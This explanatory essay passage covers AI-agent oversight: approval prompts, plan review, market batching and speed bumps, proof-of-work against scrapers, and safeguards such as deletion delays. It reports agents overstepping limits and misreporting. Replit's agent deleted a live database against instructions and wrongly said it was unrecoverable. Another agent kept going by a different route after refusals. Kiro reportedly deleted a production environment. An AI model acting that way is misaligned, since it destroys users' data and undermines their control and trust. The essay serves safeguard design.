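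The 60% in the last row comes from an experiment with a different kind of prompt, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount of money or recipient.

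People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They seem to have considered the consequences, since 88% allowed an unnecessary phone call to the airport, but only 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

This is much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw few prompts, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so they had good reason to keep reading. An unrequested action is also not necessarily dangerous. In both studies, participants had nothing real to lose.

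Yan's results also show that people don't always become more careful when they are asked less often. In a second group, an AI model allowed 8 of the actions and asked people about the other 10, including all 7 that were unrequested. These people blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no visible improvement over the group asked about all 18. Going from 18 prompts to 10 may be too small a change to matter, but going from several hundred to 10 could have a large effect.

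A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions.

Yan can't say why they approved so many. The four categories were broad, and "never delete anything" would also have blocked deletions the user wanted. A narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one colleague, might have let people make more decisions beforehand.

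Large operators of AI agents already reserve human review for a small share of cases. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, automated monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's own agents in August 2026. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of the most urgent cases. With so few cases, reviewers can look at each one closely, but they never see what the monitors miss unless they also read a few records chosen at random.

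### Approving a plan or approving each step

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic presents this as evidence that people examine some kinds of request more closely than others. Users are asked to approve plans less often than commands, and a plan concerns something they care about, such as whether the agent has understood the problem.

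But a plan also contains more to disagree with. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and their objections are independent of each other, the chance that they object to at least one step in a plan of 16 is:

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So the same level of attention per step could produce both figures. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step. A direct test would be to put the same dangerous command in a plan for half of the testers and in a single prompt for the other half, then compare how many in each group object.

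*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the most information, while the common prompt that shows one raw command gives very little. A user who sees a command to delete a folder may not know whether the agent is deleting its own temporary files or replacing the project's database. A plan can explain this if it is accurate.

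People can also accept large decisions too readily. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If there were two options each time, people who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, because these decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But an organisation that relied on the analyst for a second opinion would often have received the agent's opinion instead.

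Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent keeps to it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before it starts, a person approves one card that lists the samples it may use, the objective, the budget and the method. The agent then works without prompting the person again, while software checks every experiment it submits against the approved limits.

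Without that enforcement, the agent may do more than the user intended. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others as well.

### Where a person's decision adds most

Human approval is most useful when requests are few, a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and each request contains enough information to judge it. Other actions can run without approval if the user can undo them or a reliable check covers them. For example, auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review because the developer can see and reverse those edits later.

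*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, keeps approval prompts for the more important actions. By default, its agents can read logs and work on the user's project files without asking, but they need approval before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers are using.

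A prompt for such an action should state the consequence, which the command often doesn't reveal. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can undo the action and how. A request such as "This deletes 1,240 customer records. The last backup is nine days old" lets a person who can't read the command make a sensible decision. The program that shows the prompt should take those facts from the database, because the agent's own account may contain the same mistake as the command.

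The person should also be able to reject a whole approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent. The agent stopped asking but continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. A "Deny" button doesn't show whether the person objects to one command or to the purpose behind it, so the prompt should let them say which.

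*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its work. Someone who has to deliver that work in three hours, for example, has a strong reason to press "Approve". A company could have someone without such a stake review a handful of production changes a week, but not every command.

People may not read even a rare, well-written prompt carefully, so an organisation has to check whether they do. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks need evidence of where human review changes an agent's actions and where it only adds delay. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

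An organisation could get such evidence by repeating Anthropic's test from time to time on its own staff and projects. If reviewers approve most of the planted requests, the organisation needs a better prompt, a better-informed reviewer or a safeguard that doesn't depend on human review.

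## Speed limits, delays and undo in systems where machines act

Some safeguards work even if nobody reads a prompt and the agent ignores costs, because they change what a system accepts and when. If a server keeps every deleted file for 30 days, the owner can recover a file during that time whether a person or a program deleted it. Stock exchanges are a good place to study such rules because trading programs have competed on speed there for years.

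### Two traders racing for one stale price

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. When news changes what a share is worth, offers made earlier are out of date until the sellers withdraw them. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that processing orders one at a time is a flawed design because it makes traders compete on speed.

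Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news raises their value to $10.10. Trader A has paid for a fast connection and reacts in 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), while trader B takes 140. A buys all the shares and gains $100, the dealer loses $100, and B gets nothing. The dealer can try to cancel the offer, but the cancellation has to arrive before A's order. To cover such losses, dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

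B now has a reason to buy the fast connection too. Suppose the connection costs $30,000 a year, there are 1,000 such chances a year, and traders with equal speed share them equally.

| | B stays slow | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| A stays slow | A gains $50,000, B gains $50,000 | A gains nothing, B gains $70,000 |
| A buys speed | A gains $70,000, B gains nothing | A gains $20,000, B gains $20,000 |

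Each trader does better by buying speed, whatever the other does, but if both buy it, each ends up $30,000 worse off than if neither had.

Budish and his co-authors propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treats them as simultaneous, and sets one price for all the trades. A and B now both want the dealer's 1,000 shares and can't see each other's bids, so each has to bid close to $10.10 to avoid losing to the other. The dealer therefore sells at about the right price.

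Speed still matters if the news arrives so close to the auction that A's order gets in but B's is too late. For that, the news must arrive within a particular 40 of the 100,000 microseconds between auctions, which happens one time in 2,500. A's faster connection then earns about $40 a year, so neither trader would pay $30,000 for it.

The drawback of periodic auctions is that no new price can form between them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews evidence from Taiwan, which shortened its auction interval from 25 seconds to 5 by 2014 and switched to continuous trading in 2020. After the switch, trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, but accuracy improved little for large ones. However, faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the smaller stocks.

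Taiwan's results are a reason for caution about long intervals, but they may not apply to an interval of a tenth of a second, because 5 seconds is 50 times as long. Several European venues hold periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but regulators found that 99.9% of the orders in them followed prices set elsewhere, so these auctions can't show how well prices would form if a whole market used them.

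### Exchanges that delay orders

An exchange can also slow orders down without giving up continuous trading. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX explained in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the delay protects its clients' orders from fast traders who know a price is stale.

If the delay applied equally to everything, A would still arrive 40 microseconds ahead of B. But Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, point out that some orders have a price that automatically follows the wider market, and that IEX updates those prices without delay. If the dealer's offer is one of these orders, IEX has time to change its price to $10.10 while A's order is still travelling through the coil.

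A laboratory experiment by Khapko and Zoican, which the review also covers, supports this explanation. Participants invested 20% less in speed when traders offering prices could cancel without delay, but a delay that applied to everyone made no difference. It also didn't matter whether the delay was fixed or random.

*Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2019) studies IEX's change from a private trading venue to a public exchange. IEX moved stocks over in alphabetical order, so Hu could compare stocks that had already moved with those still waiting. Trading costs fell on average, and so did losses to better-informed traders. But Hu suggests that IEX's new legal status may also have contributed, by making it easier to trade across several exchanges at once.

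A delay can also harm other traders, depending on who is exempt. In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by 1 to 3 milliseconds. Traders offering prices could avoid the delay by paying a higher fee and placing large enough orders.

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 10,000 shares and sends orders to several exchanges at once. Alpha delays its order, so the others arrive first. Fast sellers on Alpha see the resulting trades, guess that a large buyer is active, and withdraw their offers before the fund's order gets through. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that about two thirds of the shares on offer at Alpha disappeared in this way once trading began on any exchange, up from 15% before the change.

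Fast sellers on Alpha earned over 1 cent more per share, while traders offering prices on other exchanges lost more to well-informed buyers. Across the market, the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 0.2 cents. A 0.2-cent increase would cost the pension fund at most $20 on its 10,000 shares, but such trades happen all day.

The size of the harm is in dispute. A Bank of Canada paper, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no evidence that Alpha's redesign affected trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the delay's effect. Chen and colleagues tried to isolate it by comparing Alpha with an exchange that had similar fees and no delay. They found that fast traders offering prices earned more on Alpha and slow ones did worse.

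Small details can matter as much as the length of the delay. Zhu (2022) found that a nearly identical delay at another exchange, NYSE American, had a very different effect from IEX's. Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that delays usually improve trading on the exchange that adopts them, but that the effect on the whole market is unclear, partly because the exchanges with delays were small.

### Would batching help in markets of AI agents?

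Speed can also win when AI agents do the buying. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI assistants look for a restaurant or contractor for customers, other AI agents represent the businesses, and the two sides exchange messages, offers and payments.

The assistants chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first offer, but when hiring contractors it still chose that offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues put the overall advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times.

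If the offers were equally good, taking the first one did the customer no harm. It does harm when a better offer arrives later, and when businesses learn that replying faster wins more orders than lowering the price. They may then spend money on speed for the same reason as traders A and B.

But the cause is different. On a stock exchange, the rules give the stale shares to whoever arrives first, so B can't get them by waiting. In the simulated market, the assistants could have waited for other offers. The marketplace could make them wait by holding all offers for ten seconds and delivering them together.

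This would help if assistants choose the first offer because they haven't seen the others, but less so if they also prefer whatever comes first in a list. When Bansal and colleagues varied the order of search results, leading models such as GPT-4.1 chose about evenly among three identical businesses, while one small model strongly preferred the third. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels shown side by side, and five, all small, picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time whatever its price or quality. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a strong bias towards earlier options among AI shopping agents. A marketplace that batches offers should therefore put each batch in random order, so that businesses can't gain by being first.

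It should also limit the number of offers in a batch. In the simulated market, showing assistants 100 search results instead of three lowered the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads an assistant to contact more unsuitable businesses, one of which may send the first offer.

Batching offers appears to be untested in such a market. Bansal and colleagues measured the bias but didn't try this remedy. In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue that a market's rules deserve as much attention as its agents. They discuss batch auctions but report no experiment. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested formal rules for pairing up AI agents. The results came closest to what the designers intended when honesty was each participant's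 best strategy. That is encouraging for market rules in general, but it doesn't show how agents respond to a batch of offers.

Researchers could easily use the Microsoft simulation to test whether the bias comes from impatience or from the order of the list. They could make the best offer arrive last, then compare immediate delivery with batches in order of arrival and batches in random order. If only the random batches led more customers to the best offer, the bias would come from the order of the list.

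### Puzzles as a price per request

Batching works when a marketplace controls the delivery of offers, but anyone can send requests to an email server or website at almost no cost. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to spend computing time rather than pay a fee.

Before a server accepts an email, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle based on the message and its recipient, so the same solution won't work for another email. Solving the puzzle takes a while, but the server can check the answer almost instantly. If each puzzle takes 10 seconds, someone who sends 20 emails a day uses 200 seconds of computing time, probably without noticing. A spammer with one computer would need about 116 days to send a million.

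The weakness of making senders solve a computational puzzle for each email is that the burden depends on what computing costs them. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to stop spam, and reached similar answers for spammers who pay for computing and those who use hijacked computers. Using data from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles this hard would also prevent many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

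If every email required solving a 10-second puzzle, a spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers could send 86.4 million emails a day. Making the puzzles 100 times harder would cut this to 864,000, which is still a lot of spam, but it would also limit an ordinary computer to 86 emails a day. A club using one such computer would need almost six days to email its 500 members.

Websites have revived computational puzzles to deal with AI scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk for AI companies. Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before showing the site. With a common setting, the browser has to find a number that produces a code starting with four zeros. Each character in the code has 16 possible values, so this takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. The browser then receives a pass that normally lasts a week.

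GNOME, a free software project, reported in 2025 that its site had received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours and only about 3% had passed the Anubis puzzle. This is good evidence that Anubis stopped a lot of traffic, but some of that traffic may have come from people who left or whose browsers couldn't run the puzzle. It also doesn't show that the computation required by the puzzle stopped the scrapers, because a simple scraper that can't run a web page's code fails however easy the puzzle is.

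In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that a well-prepared scraper using a small cloud computer could obtain passes for about 11,500 websites in six minutes, at practically no cost. The computer would make about 2 million attempts a second and solve each puzzle in about 0.03 seconds. The same month, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles.

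Anubis can burden human visitors more than scrapers. The wait is usually short, but some phone users reported delays of up to two minutes, and people who block JavaScript, the code that web pages run, can't get in at all. Harder puzzles would lengthen the wait most on the slowest phones. Anubis therefore seems to have worked mainly by stopping scrapers that couldn't yet run its code, and this advantage shrinks as they adapt.

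A website can combine the puzzle with a rate limit, such as 60 pages a minute for each pass. But the small cloud computer could get 10,000 passes in a little over five minutes, so the limit wouldn't slow a determined scraper much. A rate limit works better when the actor can't easily get another identity. A company that runs its own AI agent can ensure this by giving the agent one account and counting everything done through it.

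### The AWS interruption of December 2025

A limit on an agent's account can reduce the damage from repeated mistakes, but a single deletion can stop a service. This reportedly happened in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, causing a 13-hour interruption. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as relayed by GeekWire, that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup on which the service ran.

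Amazon blames user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions) and that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

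Both accounts can be true. The agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and the role may have allowed it to. Amazon's statement doesn't deny the deletion. A person with the same role could presumably have done the same damage, but might also have recognised that deleting a working environment was an extreme way to fix a fault, so the agent's choice matters as well as the permissions.

Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Stack notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves access once and the agent then works alone, the review may not catch a later decision to delete something.

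Other safeguards would have acted at different points:

- **Narrower permissions** would have made the delete command fail.
- **Delayed deletion** would have kept the old environment for a set period. If AWS had switched it off at once but kept it intact, the interruption would still have begun, but engineers might have ended it by switching the environment back on.
- **A separate backup** would have protected any data in the environment. It would have done less for the interruption, because engineers would still have had to rebuild the service.
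- **A rate limit** on commands would have done little, because one deletion may have been enough.

The public accounts don't explain why the interruption lasted 13 hours, so it's unclear how much time delayed deletion would have saved. It would have been safest to create the new environment, move the service to it, and delete the old one a few days later.

### A lost database and what could have saved it

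In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin published his exchanges with the agent as they happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

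The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed it, he might have lost records that the system still held. A program that offers undo should therefore show the user what it can restore, without relying on the agent's account.

The safeguards differ in what they preserve. Suppose an agent starts deleting a database of 2,400 records at 4 pm, the owner notices at 5 pm, and the last backup was at 2 am.

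| Safeguard | What happens to the live records | What the owner has after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 2,400 disappear | Nothing |
| Seven-day deletion delay | All 2,400 become unavailable, but the system keeps them | Everything as it was at 4 pm |
| Separate nightly backup | All 2,400 disappear | Everything as it was at 2 am, without the next 14 hours of changes |
| Limit of 100 deleted records an hour | 100 disappear and 2,300 remain | The 2,300 records |

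The rate limit has to count records rather than commands, because one command can delete the whole database. It also gives the owner less time to catch a mistake than the other measures do. At 100 records an hour, the database would be empty after a day, so a mistake on Friday evening could destroy everything by Monday. With a seven-day deletion delay, the owner could still cancel the deletion on Monday.

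A delay is more likely to work if people notice that something is missing. AWS applies this to encryption keys, which customers need to read their protected data. When someone asks to delete a key, AWS disables it but waits 7 to 30 days before deleting it. Programs that still need the key start to fail, which alerts the owner while they can still cancel the deletion. This method exposes mistakes by causing a temporary interruption, so it suits things the owner believes nobody is using.

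An agent can destroy data without triggering a deletion delay. If it replaces every customer's address with a blank, it hasn't deleted any records, so the system may not keep the old addresses. A separate backup covers this case if it keeps several older copies rather than replacing yesterday's good copy with today's blank one.

Replit responded to Lemkin's loss mainly by separating the development database from the live one. An agent that makes the same mistake in the development database destroys only a test copy. But someone eventually has to apply the finished changes to the live database, where a faulty change can still do damage, so separation doesn't replace backups.

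The agent's account shouldn't be able to shorten the deletion delay, raise the rate limit or erase the backups. When a command fails, some agents keep trying other ways to get the same result, and an agent trying to free up disk space may delete an old backup as it would any other large file.
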